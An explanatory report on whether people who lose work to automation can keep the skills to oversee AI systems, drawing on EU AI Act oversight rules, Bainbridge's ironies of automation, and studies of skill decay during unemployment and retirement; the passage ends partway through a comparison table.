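# Can people who no longer work keep the competence to oversee AI?

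## What does overseeing AI ask of people?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people watching, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system, with the knowledge and authority to do so. Laws, company policies and many technical plans for safe AI rely on it. The people who do it mostly learned how in ordinary paid jobs. Programmers learned to spot bad code by writing code, and radiologists learned to doubt a scan by reading many scans. AI is now taking over part of that work. If it takes over most of it, many people will face displacement, which means losing a job, or the chance of one, because the work has gone to a machine, another place or another firm. It is unclear whether enough people would still be able to tell when an AI system is wrong. Much of the evidence is older than today's AI and comes from research on memory, unemployment, declining industrial regions and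 organisations that lost the ability to do things they once did well.

### A reviewer and a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a program to calculate drug doses for children, and an AI system maintains the program. The AI system proposes a change to how the program rounds small doses. The change passes the automated tests, and a human reviewer has to approve or reject it.

The reviewer needs some general skill, the kind useful in almost any job. It takes basic numeracy, for example, to see that rounding to the nearest milligram barely changes a dose of 500 milligrams but can double a dose of half a milligram. The reviewer also needs task-specific skill, such as being able to read this sort of code and knowing from experience where dosing software tends to break. Neither helps much without knowledge of the current situation. If the children's ward switched last week to a pump that takes doses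 in micrograms, a change that was harmless a month ago is now dangerous. The reviewer also needs time to spend an hour on this change, rather than four minutes because sixty more are waiting. Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to stop the change, even when a manager wants it live by noon.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, analyse a very similar case, in which staff review changes to an important software service while an automated checker does most of the detailed checking. They define verification capacity as the ability to detect a specified error without that checker. The error has to be specified because a reviewer may be good at catching a wrong unit but bad at catching a security hole. They also distinguish between skilled people who have lost track of what is going on, people who trust the tool too readily, and people whose skill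 has faded. Any of these people might approve the faulty dose calculation, and the hospital's records would show the same thing in each case, a name, a date and an approval. A briefing would bring the first group up to date, but it would not restore lost skill.

### What the law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act makes much of this list a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to make effective oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, override it, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output and to miss what it fails to flag. For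 systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. This covers the hospital reviewer's skill and power to refuse. The article does not explicitly mention time or knowledge of the current situation, though "support" could include both. As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

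Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted that July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, which the National Law Review says include medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also softened a general duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

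A law can require competent overseers even if none exist. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made by an algorithm alone, some require that officials keep discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argues that by relying on it anyway, the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid blame for the harm. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit the plan for public review and approval. Governments have not followed this advice. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a human reviewer as fast becoming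 the default safeguard in American public-sector policy.

Green's survey predates today's AI systems and covers only government. But Green's doubts about human oversight apply even if no one loses a job. If people already cannot do what the policies require, mass unemployment would destroy less oversight than one might fear, because less of it exists now.

### Reviewers, regulators and voters

Green's proposal also moves part of the burden away from the person at the screen. Oversight happens at three levels, and each requires different things from people.

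The operator or reviewer judges individual outputs and needs everything on the hospital reviewer's list. Task-specific skill matters most here, and it is narrow, so a good reviewer of dosing software would probably be a poor reviewer of loan decisions.

An auditor or regulator judges whole systems and the organisations that run them. They must know what evidence a safe system should produce, recognise when it is missing, and test whether the hospital's reviewers can catch errors, but they need not be able to write the dosing program. Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state's authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant standards. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum article from July 2026, notes that the EU's AI Office must draw much of its expertise from the companies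 it regulates. A regulator in that position depends on the industry continuing to employ and train people.

Voters decide what AI may be used for and who is accountable for it. They need enough literacy and numeracy to follow an argument about risk, some sense of which experts to trust, and representatives who can explain technical facts in political terms. The World Economic Forum's article describes elected bodies as already struggling to do this. Voters cannot inspect code and do not need to. The competence they need is nearly all general skill, so it would suffer most if long unemployment weakened reading, arithmetic and memory across a population, and hardly at all if a few specialists lost some of their expertise.

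### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea that automation makes people worse at backing it up is more than forty years old. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around its target. Such skills fade without use, and an expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may be no better than a beginner. This is a particular problem at take-over, because something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

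People also recall knowledge best when they use it often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day, which former manual operators monitored, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations would not have those skills. A third problem affects even operators who have forgotten nothing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has had no time to get a feel for what the process is doing, whereas manual operators might come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do so.

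Monitoring a computer is also hard. Even a motivated person can pay proper attention for only about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. And if a company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than people, a person cannot check its decisions as they happen, a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

Bainbridge suggested giving operators some manual control in every shift, or practice on simulators, but warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give their operators the least practice.

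*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. Some of its arguments also apply to the hospital reviewer better than others. Much of the paper concerns people who must act quickly, while the reviewer can usually hold a software change until the next day. Bainbridge accepted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. But the paper's points about practice do not depend on speed, and they largely apply to the hospital too.

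Gan and Gan add an economic reason why organisations might let the skill go. Their simulation compares an organisation that has a mediocre automated checker with one that has an excellent one. While the checkers work, the first organisation catches 86.8 percent of errors and the second 99.3 percent. The second organisation therefore stops paying for routine practice. It foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error, but still finds that practice is not worth the money. When the checkers first fail, its staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, against 75.0 percent in the first organisation. These figures come from a model with chosen settings, and nobody has measured them in a real workplace.

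### From automation to unemployment

Bainbridge's operators kept their jobs, and so does the hypothetical lawyer in the World Economic Forum's article, who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may lose the feel for what a contract has left out. The article's "oversight paradox" is close to Bainbridge's argument, applied to office work: people become competent through practice, AI now does the work that gave them practice, and so oversight weakens as AI improves. The article is an opinion piece, and it gives no figures for its claim that in many cases today's overseers could no longer do the job without AI. It describes deskilling, in which people still in work lose skill because a tool now does the part of the job that kept them in practice.

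Mitchell (2026), in *Beyond Symbolic Control*, takes the further step to displacement. As AI replaces expert workers, Mitchell argues, the number of people capable of real oversight shrinks, and those who remain in charge increasingly approve things they cannot evaluate. Mitchell runs a company that develops AI systems with built-in governance, so has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, and the paper asserts the link between lost jobs and lost overseers without measuring it. Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises:

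1. Overseeing AI takes expertise. Experiments that count how many of an AI system's errors people catch bear on this, and so do estimates of how many overseers a society needs.
2. People form expertise, and keep it, through work. The evidence here includes tests of people after months without practice, comparisons of the same people in and out of work, and studies of how beginners become experts.
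3. Displacement takes that work away. The records of laid-off workers, of regions that lost their main industry, and of entry-level hiring show how completely and for how long.
4. Nothing else replaces it. Simulators, refresher courses and unpaid practice are the obvious candidates, and some professions have relied on the first two for decades.

The worry depends on all four premises. It also depends on using "work" in two senses, doing the task in the second premise and having a job in the third. People can do a task without having a job, as amateur astronomers do, and the strength of the worry depends largely on how far this is possible. Oversight is also a job, and may keep some people in practice. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find that experiments suggest a move from producing work to checking it, but that this shift barely appears in labour-market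 data so far.

Margondai and colleagues are also cautious about the claim that relying on a tool ruins the underlying skill. Reviews of dozens of classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Generative AI may be different, because it takes over composing the answer as well as the arithmetic, but they treat that as an open question. Early studies from medicine and a longer record from aviation tend to support the worry that relying on tools erodes skill.

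### Three ways to lose competence

Even if all four premises hold, competence can disappear in different ways. The simplest is that people lose a skill they had. Three years after being laid off, for example, the hospital's reviewer no longer sees at a glance what is wrong with a rounding rule. Psychologists call this skill decay and measure it by retesting people after a period without practice.

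The skill can also be lost because beginners never gain it. The hospital keeps its experienced reviewer but stops hiring juniors, because AI now does the simple fixes they used to learn on. Nobody forgets anything, and nothing seems wrong for years, until the reviewer retires and no junior has learned to take over.

The third way is that the institution that organised the skill breaks up. Suppose the dosing program contains an odd exception that one pharmacist asked for after a near miss, and only the old team knew why. Such unwritten know-how is called tacit knowledge. If the team disbands, the hospital may no longer be able to maintain the program safely, even if each member is still competent. Researchers call this organisational forgetting.

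A refresher course may help reviewers who were laid off, but it won't help people who were never hired as juniors and so have no skills to refresh. It also won't restore the old team.

### Three research terms

Studies of these losses often give their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a person one standard deviation above the average does better than about 84 percent of people. Someone in the middle of the ranking who fell by a tenth of a standard deviation would still do better than about 46 percent. One person would hardly notice a drop that small, but it might be noticeable across a whole country.

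Panel data follow the same people over time. If unemployed people score worse on a reading test than people with jobs, unemployment may have damaged their reading, or weak readers may have been more likely to lose their jobs. A single round of testing can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the same people's scores before and after a job loss can help.

A link between unemployment and weaker reading skill does not settle whether losing a job causes the decline, since failing health may lead to both. The best test would be to decide by lottery who becomes unemployed, but researchers can't do that. The nearest substitute is quasi-random assignment, in which an event outside people's control sorts them in a way that has little to do with their abilities. When a whole factory closes, for example, good and bad workers lose their jobs together, and researchers can compare them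 with similar workers at a factory that stayed open. The two groups may still differ, because the closing factory may have lost its best people in the year before.

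## How fast do skills fade when nobody uses them?

Skill decay is easier to measure than other ways of losing competence. Researchers usually test people when their training ends and again after weeks or months without practice.

*Orthopaedic residents demonstrate retention of point of care ultrasound knowledge* reports a small study of trainee bone surgeons who took a short ultrasound course. Their average score on a practical shoulder examination fell from 79 percent straight after the course to 66 percent six months later. Their written scores rose from 51 percent before the course to 84 percent after it, then fell to 76 percent at six months, a drop that could be due to chance. The retention mentioned in the title refers only to knowledge, which the written test measured.

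The second test can understate how much skill people have lost, because taking a test is also practice. Someone who takes ten golf putts after a year off may miss the first by two feet and leave the other nine close to the hole. An average over all ten would hide most of the decline, so the better studies count only the first attempt. People can also trade speed for accuracy. A rusty typist who slows down may make no more mistakes than before, so a researcher who counts only mistakes would conclude that nothing had changed.

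### What the pooled studies found

The best-known estimates come from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues used 189 data points from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) summarises its results. People tested within a day of training had lost nothing measurable, while those tested after more than a year without practice had lost about 1.4 standard deviations. That loss would take someone from the middle of the group to below about 92 percent of it.

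That last figure is uncertain. It rests on three data points covering 275 people, and Tatel's table of the same results puts it at 1.27. The average loss was also smaller after one to three months (0.65) than after one to seven days (about 1.0), then larger after three to six months (1.39). People don't regain a skill by waiting, so this is probably because researchers used different tasks for different gaps. Several of the studies had people memorise nonsense syllables, which they may forget much faster than anything they would learn for a job. When Tatel repeated the analysis on older studies of hands-on skills alone, the loss of accuracy in the first week shrank to 0.13.

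Arthur and colleagues also compared kinds of task. Performance fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks. The loss was 1.02 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.33 when they scored speed. Arthur and colleagues had expected accuracy to decline more, reasoning that learners reach their best accuracy early in training and wrongly think they have mastered the task. Both comparisons are discouraging for oversight, since checking an AI system's work is mostly cognitive and accuracy matters more than speed.

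A newer and much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimated how the loss grows with each month instead of sorting periods without practice into bands. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

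These numbers apply only to skills with a motor component, such as putting a golf ball or inserting a breathing tube. They also average very different results. In Tatel's dissertation, on which the article builds, the length of the gap explained only about 14 percent of the real differences between accuracy results, and 5 percent for speed. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, reports that skill at defibrillation declines four to six months after training, keyhole surgery after six to eight months, and the insertion of dialysis catheters only after a year. Skill at the same task can also fade at different speeds, depending on how people do it. Kim and Ritter (2015), in *Learning, forgetting, and relearning for keystroke- and mouse-driven tasks*, taught 60 people a spreadsheet task over four days, half with keyboard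 commands and half with mouse menus. Six days later, the mouse users had slowed down more than the keyboard users.

The averages may also understate how much skill people lose. In 378 of the 1,352 results that Tatel coded, people did better after the gap than before it, and 122 of those gaps were longer than a week. Tatel suspects that some people relearned during the retest, and that others had practised during the gap without the researchers reporting it.

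### Why the monthly rate cannot run for years

It is tempting to multiply 0.08 by the number of months a person has been out of work. The figures in Tatel's dissertation show what goes wrong. Training raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average. The fitted line starts with a loss of 0.25 and adds 0.08 for each month:

predicted loss = 0.25 + 0.08 × months without practice

| Time without practice | Predicted loss, in standard deviations | Share of the training gain left |
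|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.73 | 51% |
| 12 months | 1.21 | 19% |
| 15 months | 1.45 | 3% |
| 24 months | 2.17 | −46% |
| 10 years | 9.85 | −561% |

The formula gives believable results for gaps of up to 15 months. By two years, it predicts that people will be worse at the task than they were before training, and by ten years it predicts a loss of more than six times what they learned. The loss has to level off at some point, but the data cannot show when, because 44 percent of the gaps in the main analysis were shorter than a week and only 14 out of 493 were longer than a year. Tatel excluded the two longest gaps, of five and ten years, from the calculation because they would have distorted the slope.

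If half of the remaining gain from training instead disappeared every 6.5 months, the loss could never exceed the gain, but only about 0.2 percent of the gain would be left after five years. That figure is far too low for at least one kind of learning.

### What slows the loss

Bahrick (1984), in *Semantic memory content in permastore*, tested 733 people on Spanish they had learned at school up to 50 years earlier. Most had hardly used it since. Their knowledge fell steeply for the first three to six years, then stayed level for up to 30 years before declining again. Bahrick called the stable part "permastore". Individual pieces of knowledge seemed to last either less than six years or more than 25, which suggests that only some of what people learn becomes stable during the original training.

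Bahrick had no test scores from the end of each person's schooling, so he estimated their starting level from their courses and grades. The late decline may have little to do with disuse. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope point out that in a similar study of names and faces, the marked drop after 47 years came when people were in their late sixties, so ageing could explain it. But *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, reports a similar levelling off among students of one course. They recognised 80 percent of the concepts and names after three months and 65 percent after three years, with little further loss.

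How much of a skill people keep depends heavily on how well they learned it. In Bahrick's data, people with more Spanish courses and better grades retained more throughout the 50 years. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the American research organisation MITRE, reports the same for tracking, the skill of keeping a pointer on a moving target, where retention after gaps of up to two years depended on how proficient people had been at the start. The evidence is weaker on whether it helps to keep practising after reaching the required standard. One meta-analysis that Tatel cites found a moderate benefit of 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little benefit, but 87 percent of the studies they reviewed did not give enough information to tell.

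People also tend to retain skill at complex tasks better than at simple ones, and their accuracy fades more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory exercises. This is mildly encouraging for reviewers, whose work is complex and done in the real world. Tatel could not separate the two effects, because the real-world tasks were also the more complex ones.

Occasional practice also helps. When people had some chance to use a skill during the gap, their accuracy fell by 0.06 standard deviations a month less than that of people who had none, which is a big difference given an average loss of 0.08. The practice was sometimes just an earlier retest, which supports the case for the refresher checks that some professions require. But the comparisons are between studies that differ in other ways, and Tatel found no clear benefit for speed.

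### Relearning

People can usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. In one of the earliest experiments, which Tatel recounts, the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for a little over two years, and then retrained in 11 days.

Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021), in *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, report a much longer gap. In 1998 and 1999, co-author Denis Cousineau spent 74 one-hour sessions searching small displays for unfamiliar symbols, circles with spokes, some of which were always targets and others always decoys. Cousineau tried again 22 years later, having seen the symbols now and then while preparing publications but never having practised the search. The first new session was about as fast as the original 12th search session, and the times soon approached the old best. The extra time needed for each additional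 symbol on the screen was close to its final level from the start. When given a new set of symbols, Cousineau had to learn to search for them afresh, though with some advantage over a complete beginner.

Cousineau is only one person, and a memory researcher, but larger groups show the same tendency with words. In *Savings in the relearning of mission vocabulary* (2012), 304 missionaries who had returned from Japan and Korea had a strong advantage in relearning vocabulary, although the advantage seemed to shrink with time.

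This is the most hopeful evidence in the field for the hospital's reviewer, who has been laid off for three years. A few weeks with the same dosing program might restore much of the lost skill. If an AI system has rewritten the program in the meantime, the reviewer's situation is closer to Cousineau's with the new symbols.

Relearning also takes time that an overseer may not have. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they qualified in it. A pass mark can exaggerate a modest decline, but a patient in cardiac arrest depends on the first few compressions, even if the student would improve quickly with practice. Bainbridge's plant operators also have no time to relearn when they are called to take over from a failing machine. A reviewer who can hold a software change for a week does have time, provided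 someone notices that the reviewer needs it. Reviewers may not notice this themselves. Participants in a laboratory study, *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, had poor insight into the state of their own memories, so an employer would have to test returning staff rather than ask whether they feel ready.

### The tasks closest to checking AI

Tatel and Ackerman's monthly rates of skill loss are the most precise in the literature, but they leave out the tasks most like oversight. Tatel defines a skill as requiring physical performance, which excludes reading a proposed change and judging whether it is safe. The definition also excludes visual search and spotting letters, two laboratory tasks that earlier meta-analyses included and that at least involve looking for something among distractions.

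Interpreting medical images is probably the closest match to overseeing AI. In *Effectiveness of point of care ultrasound (POCUS) simulation course and skills retention*, Japanese nurse practitioners averaged 37 out of 100 on an image interpretation test before a course, 73 just after it and 72 four months later. However, four months is a short time. Their skill at capturing the images held up equally well, so the result may reflect a good course, or practice at work in between, more than anything special about judging images.

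Cousineau's search also resembles checking because it involves finding a few important items among harmless ones. But Cousineau knew exactly which symbols to look for. The hospital's reviewer sometimes knows what to look for too, such as a dose in the wrong unit. At other times the fault is an omission, such as a missing limit on the maximum dose, and the reviewer has to remember unprompted that the limit should be there. In Bahrick's study, how much of their Spanish people retained depended partly on whether they had to recognise an answer or produce one. A reviewer's abilities to catch visible errors and to notice omissions might therefore fade at different rates, but none of these studies measured either ability.

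These studies also did not test the people who matter most, such as a reviewer with 15 years' experience who has been out of work for five. The Australian review found that most research on skill decay among health workers uses novices or recent graduates, and Tatel notes that few trainees in any field practise until a skill becomes automatic. Pilots who rarely fly by hand are closer in experience, and unemployed or retired people are closer in time away, but neither group is close on both and has been tested on checking work. Bahrick's and Gawron's findings suggest that an experienced reviewer would keep more than a recent trainee and that most of the loss would come in the first few years, but this extrapolates from studies of school Spanish and of a task with a pointer on a screen.

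## Do people lose ability while they are out of work?

Economists measure the skill people lose while out of work as skill depreciation, the yearly rate at which a person's productive skill falls through disuse. They have often inferred this rate from wages, but the estimates vary widely. *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2020) cites one estimate of 6 to 8 percent a year and another of 31 percent for white-collar workers who change industry. Wages are also a poor guide because employers may offer less to someone who has been unemployed, whether or not that person has lost any skill.

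A few researchers have measured skill directly, and two of the best studies seem to contradict each other. Unemployed Germans kept their maths skills and memory for as long as researchers followed them, but Greek teachers became worse at teaching with each year they waited for a post.

### Unemployed Germans and Americans

*Skill Depreciation during Unemployment* (Cohen, Johnston and Lindner, 2023) used a survey of Germans who registered as unemployed in 2007 and 2008. Interviewers telephoned them within two months of their job loss, and again after about six, twelve and thirty-six months. People solved three maths problems, named as many animals as they could in a minute, and tried to recall a list of ten words, once immediately and once later in the call. The maths problems ranged from one that 97 percent of people got right to one that 21 percent got right.

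Cohen and colleagues allowed for the effects of repeated testing by comparing the unemployed with people who took the tests equally often but had found a job by the first interview and kept it. They also tracked changes within each person. The unemployed did not fall behind in maths, verbal fluency or memory, and if anything their scores rose slightly.

However, the sample shrank quickly. The maths and memory results cover 682 unemployed people at six months, 296 at twelve and 144 at thirty-six, and the comparison group fell from 186 to 95 to 41. Some people had found work, others had stopped answering, and the survey included these questions for only some participants. Those who stopped answering had not been doing worse beforehand.

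Cohen and colleagues converted all the skill scores into the pay they would predict, to work out how large a decline they could have missed. They could rule out a loss worth more than 3 percent of pay after six months, or 1 percent after twelve. One standard deviation on this scale corresponds to about 22 percent of pay, so the six-month limit is about a seventh of a standard deviation. They also estimated that lost skill could explain at most 28 percent of the pay cut people took in their next job if they found work after six to twelve months, and at most 6 percent if they took twelve to thirty months. The 6 percent limit is less precise than it looks, because it comes from only 57 people and is low partly because their scores happened to go up.

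Weighting traits by how well they predict pay can also hide losses that matter for oversight. Self-rated conscientiousness, patience and trust, among other traits, fell by an estimated 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations. These estimates were too imprecise to show a real decline, and they barely affected the overall result because the traits hardly predict pay. But conscientiousness might matter much more to a hospital that needs someone to check the sixtieth software change of the day as carefully as the first.

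Cohen and colleagues then looked at Americans over 50 who had taken skills tests in another survey before and after losing their jobs. Their skills did not decline before the job loss, and those who remained unemployed showed no decline in the ten years after it. The tests could evidently detect a decline, because when people retired, their scores on the same scale fell at once by the equivalent of about 10 percent of earnings, or a third of a standard deviation.

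Unemployment did make people unhappier. Among the Americans, depression rose by 0.21 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.16. In Germany, life satisfaction fell by 0.2 to 0.3 relative to people who had quickly found work.

*Late-Career Unemployment and Cognitive Abilities* (Freise, Schmitz and Westphal, 2022) found much the same across Europe. The study followed 3,183 people who became unemployed between the ages of 50 and 65, 623 of them because of a plant closure, and compared them with similar people who had kept their jobs. On a memory test with a maximum score of 20 words, job loss lowered scores by at most 0.2 words. The gap was largest about four years after the job loss and then disappeared. For the plant-closure group, the study ruled out an average loss larger than 15 percent of a standard deviation.

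But most of these people were not out of work for long. The median spell of unemployment was 1.3 years, and only 26 percent were unemployed at the next interview, about two years after the one that first recorded the job loss. The study is better evidence about how losing a job affects memory than about how years without work would affect it.

### Greek teachers on a waiting list

Until 2011, Greece guaranteed a public teaching post to everyone with an education degree, but there were rarely enough posts. Graduates joined a waiting list for their subject in the order they graduated. When a school needed a temporary teacher, the job went to the person at the top of the list.

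The exact date of a degree depended largely on luck. A university conferred it when the last important grade came in, which could depend on the date of an oral examination or on how quickly a lecturer marked a thesis. Suppose two maths teachers finish a couple of weeks apart in July 2004. The first gets a post that autumn, while the second just misses out and waits another year. The two may be equally good teachers, so if the second teacher's pupils later do worse, the wait is a likely reason.

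Dinerstein and colleagues therefore compared only teachers of the same subject who had graduated in the same month. Some teachers could move up the list, for example because they had three children, so the researchers used each teacher's original place on it to predict how long they would wait. Teachers at the back of the list waited about a year and a half longer than those at the front.

They also checked whether the lottery was fair. Among people who graduated in the same month, those lower on the list had not earned worse university grades and were no more likely to give up waiting, which matters because 52 percent of the 2003 graduates had left the lists by 2010. They also tested whether struggling districts happened to receive the teachers who had waited longest. If so, low scores in the national examinations should also have been associated with long waits among teachers of music or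 physical education, who came through the same system but whose subjects were not examined. The scores were not associated with those teachers' waits.

In 22 schools where the researchers could match teachers to pupils, each extra year a teacher had spent without a formal job lowered pupils' scores by 0.052 standard deviations. Teachers do not differ very much in their effect on exam results, so a drop of this size would take a teacher from the middle of the ranking to below about 59 percent of colleagues. The 0.052 estimate is based on only 42 temporary teachers. A second analysis, of school districts across the country, gave a similar figure of 0.068 per class, although waiting-list position predicted waiting time only weakly in the district data.

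The pupils did worse in both semesters and in the end-of-year examination. These teachers had not caught up after a year back in the classroom, although people in laboratory studies relearn old skills quickly.

Part of the gap arose because the teachers who waited had missed a year of experience. To separate missed learning from lost skill, Dinerstein and colleagues compared teachers who had taught for the same number of years but had waited for different lengths of time. In their model, skill wears away at a constant rate each year, and a year of teaching adds something back:

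skill next year = skill this year × (1 − depreciation + gain from teaching)

The district data gave a depreciation rate of 4.3 percent a year and a gain of 6.8 percent from a year of teaching. A working teacher therefore improves by 2.5 percent a year, while one who is waiting to teach gains nothing and gets 4.3 percent worse. Lost skill accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap between them.

In the 22 schools, whose teachers were more experienced, the estimated depreciation was 17.2 percent a year. The standard error was 22.5 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be zero. The same estimates would mean that these teachers got almost 13 percent worse each year they taught, which is hard to believe.

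If each of the two rates compounded over a long absence, the share of skill left after n years would be (1 − depreciation)ⁿ. The last column follows from the model, in which pupils' scores depend on the logarithm of the teacher's skill.

| Depreciation per year | Skill left after 5 years | Skill left after 10 years | Fall in pupils' scores after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 80% | 64% | 0.44 standard deviations |
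| 17.2% | 39% | 15% | 1.89 standard deviations |

The last figure is implausibly large. It implies that ten years away would reduce a teacher's effect on pupils by more than eight times the standard deviation among teachers, which was only 0.23. Experienced teachers may lose some ability, but they cannot keep losing it at that rate for a decade.

The lower rate is more believable but still uncertain. Its margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 8 percent a year, which would leave 94 to 43 percent of the skill after ten years. Waits of three or four years were common, so the ten-year figures hold only if the loss continues at the same pace for much longer than most of these teachers waited.

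### Literacy can fade too

A Swedish study, *Time out of work and skill depreciation* (Edin and Gustavsson, 2005), found that general skill fell among people who were out of work. This complicates the simplest way to reconcile the German and Greek results, which is to say that unemployment erodes task-specific skill but spares general skill. The study used the scores of 622 adults who took a literacy test in 1994 and an equivalent one in 1998. The test asked people to make sense of everyday documents, such as a medicine label or instructions for adjusting a bicycle, which is a general skill by most definitions. A year without a job took someone from the middle of the ranking to between the 44th and 45th percentile, a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations. Longer absences brought proportionately larger losses.

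Only 73 of the 622 people were out of work at the second test, and about one in ten of those had a long-term illness, which could harm both their reading and their chances of having a job. The people without jobs in 1998 had also scored lower in 1994 than similar people who were working in 1998. Edin and Gustavsson adjusted for this, but without a third test they could not rule out that some people's reading was already getting worse and that they lost their jobs because of it. The American data include tests from before the job loss and show no decline beforehand, but those tests measured other skills in an older group.

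A larger German study suggests that using a skill helps to preserve it. *Age and Cognitive Skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2024) analysed literacy and numeracy tests that 3,263 adults took twice, about three and a half years apart. On average, literacy improved until the age of 46 and numeracy until 41. The researchers then divided those who had jobs by how many listed activities, such as reading manuals or working out a budget, they did at least once a month. People above the median showed no decline at any age up to 65, while those below it began to decline in their mid-thirties.

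This also held within occupations. Among white-collar workers over 40, only those who used their skills often kept improving. Use at home counted about half as much as use at work, so someone who loses a job does not necessarily lose all the benefit.

The size of the difference between frequent and infrequent users depends on a statistical correction. People who do badly on one test have often had a bad day and tend to do better on the next, while lucky high scorers tend to do worse. Hanushek and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that everyone's scores move towards the same average. Without the correction, even frequent users seemed to lose numeracy after 40. But frequent users may score well because they are good at maths. Their scores would then move towards a higher average, and the correction would exaggerate their progress.

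People may also avoid tasks that involve maths because their maths skills are declining, so the study supports the idea that use preserves skill but doesn't prove it.

### Retirement

Retired people have usually been away from work for longer than the unemployed, and there are many more studies of them. *Retirement and Cognitive Function in Later Life* (White, Arp and Coe, 2025) reviews this research. Most studies find that retirement either has no effect on mental ability or reduces it, while a few find that former manual workers improve.

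People often retire because their health or memory is already failing, which makes it hard to tell whether retirement itself causes decline. Many economists get around this by using pension ages. Reaching the state pension age makes people much more likely to retire but should not in itself harm their memory, so a sudden change in memory at that age probably comes from retirement. This method only measures the effect on people who retire because their pension has started, not on people whose employer replaced them with a machine at 52.

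In a preliminary version of the review, Coe, Arp and White (2025) judged only 12 of 42 studies to have a low risk of bias. Of the studies that looked at the move into retirement, 20 found a decline and six found none. Studies that dealt better with failing health and adjusted for education and sex were more likely to find no effect. For example, a well-known 2010 study by Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different pension ages and found that retirement caused a large, immediate loss of memory. Later researchers showed that this estimate was greatly exaggerated because the study had ignored education.

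In one study in the review, Mosca and Wright looked at women whom Irish law had kept out of work for decades by requiring them to leave their jobs when they married. They used the abolition of this rule to estimate how a long absence from work affected mental ability later in life, and found that each additional year out of work brought a mild decline. The women's situation resembles displacement more closely than ordinary retirement does, because they left young and had no choice.

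The results also depend on which abilities researchers measure. *Retirement and Cognitive Abilities* reports that fluid intelligence, which people use to handle new problems, fell by around 13 percent of a standard deviation for each year in retirement. It found no change in crystallised intelligence, the knowledge people have built up. A retired reviewer with that pattern might remember how dosing errors usually arise but be slower to work out an unfamiliar one.

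The evidence is mixed on whether people who leave demanding jobs lose the most mental ability, as we would expect if ability depends on exercise. Arnhold (2026), in *Retirement Effects on Cognitive Functioning*, studied 25,876 Europeans and found that retiring reduced memory among men who had spent their careers in less complex full-time jobs. Men from more complex full-time jobs showed no significant effect, and women from such jobs improved. Demanding work may explain this by building up a reserve that protects people later. That reserve may not last, though, because memory still declined the longer people were retired, both among women and among men who had worked full-time.

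### Why the results differ

The studies of people below retirement age differ in several ways at once:

| Study | People | What the researchers measured | Time out of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, Germany | Newly unemployed, average age about 35 | Maths, verbal fluency, memory | Up to 3 years | No decline |
| Cohen and colleagues, United States | Unemployed, over 50 | Memory, simple maths, vocabulary | Up to 10 years | No decline |
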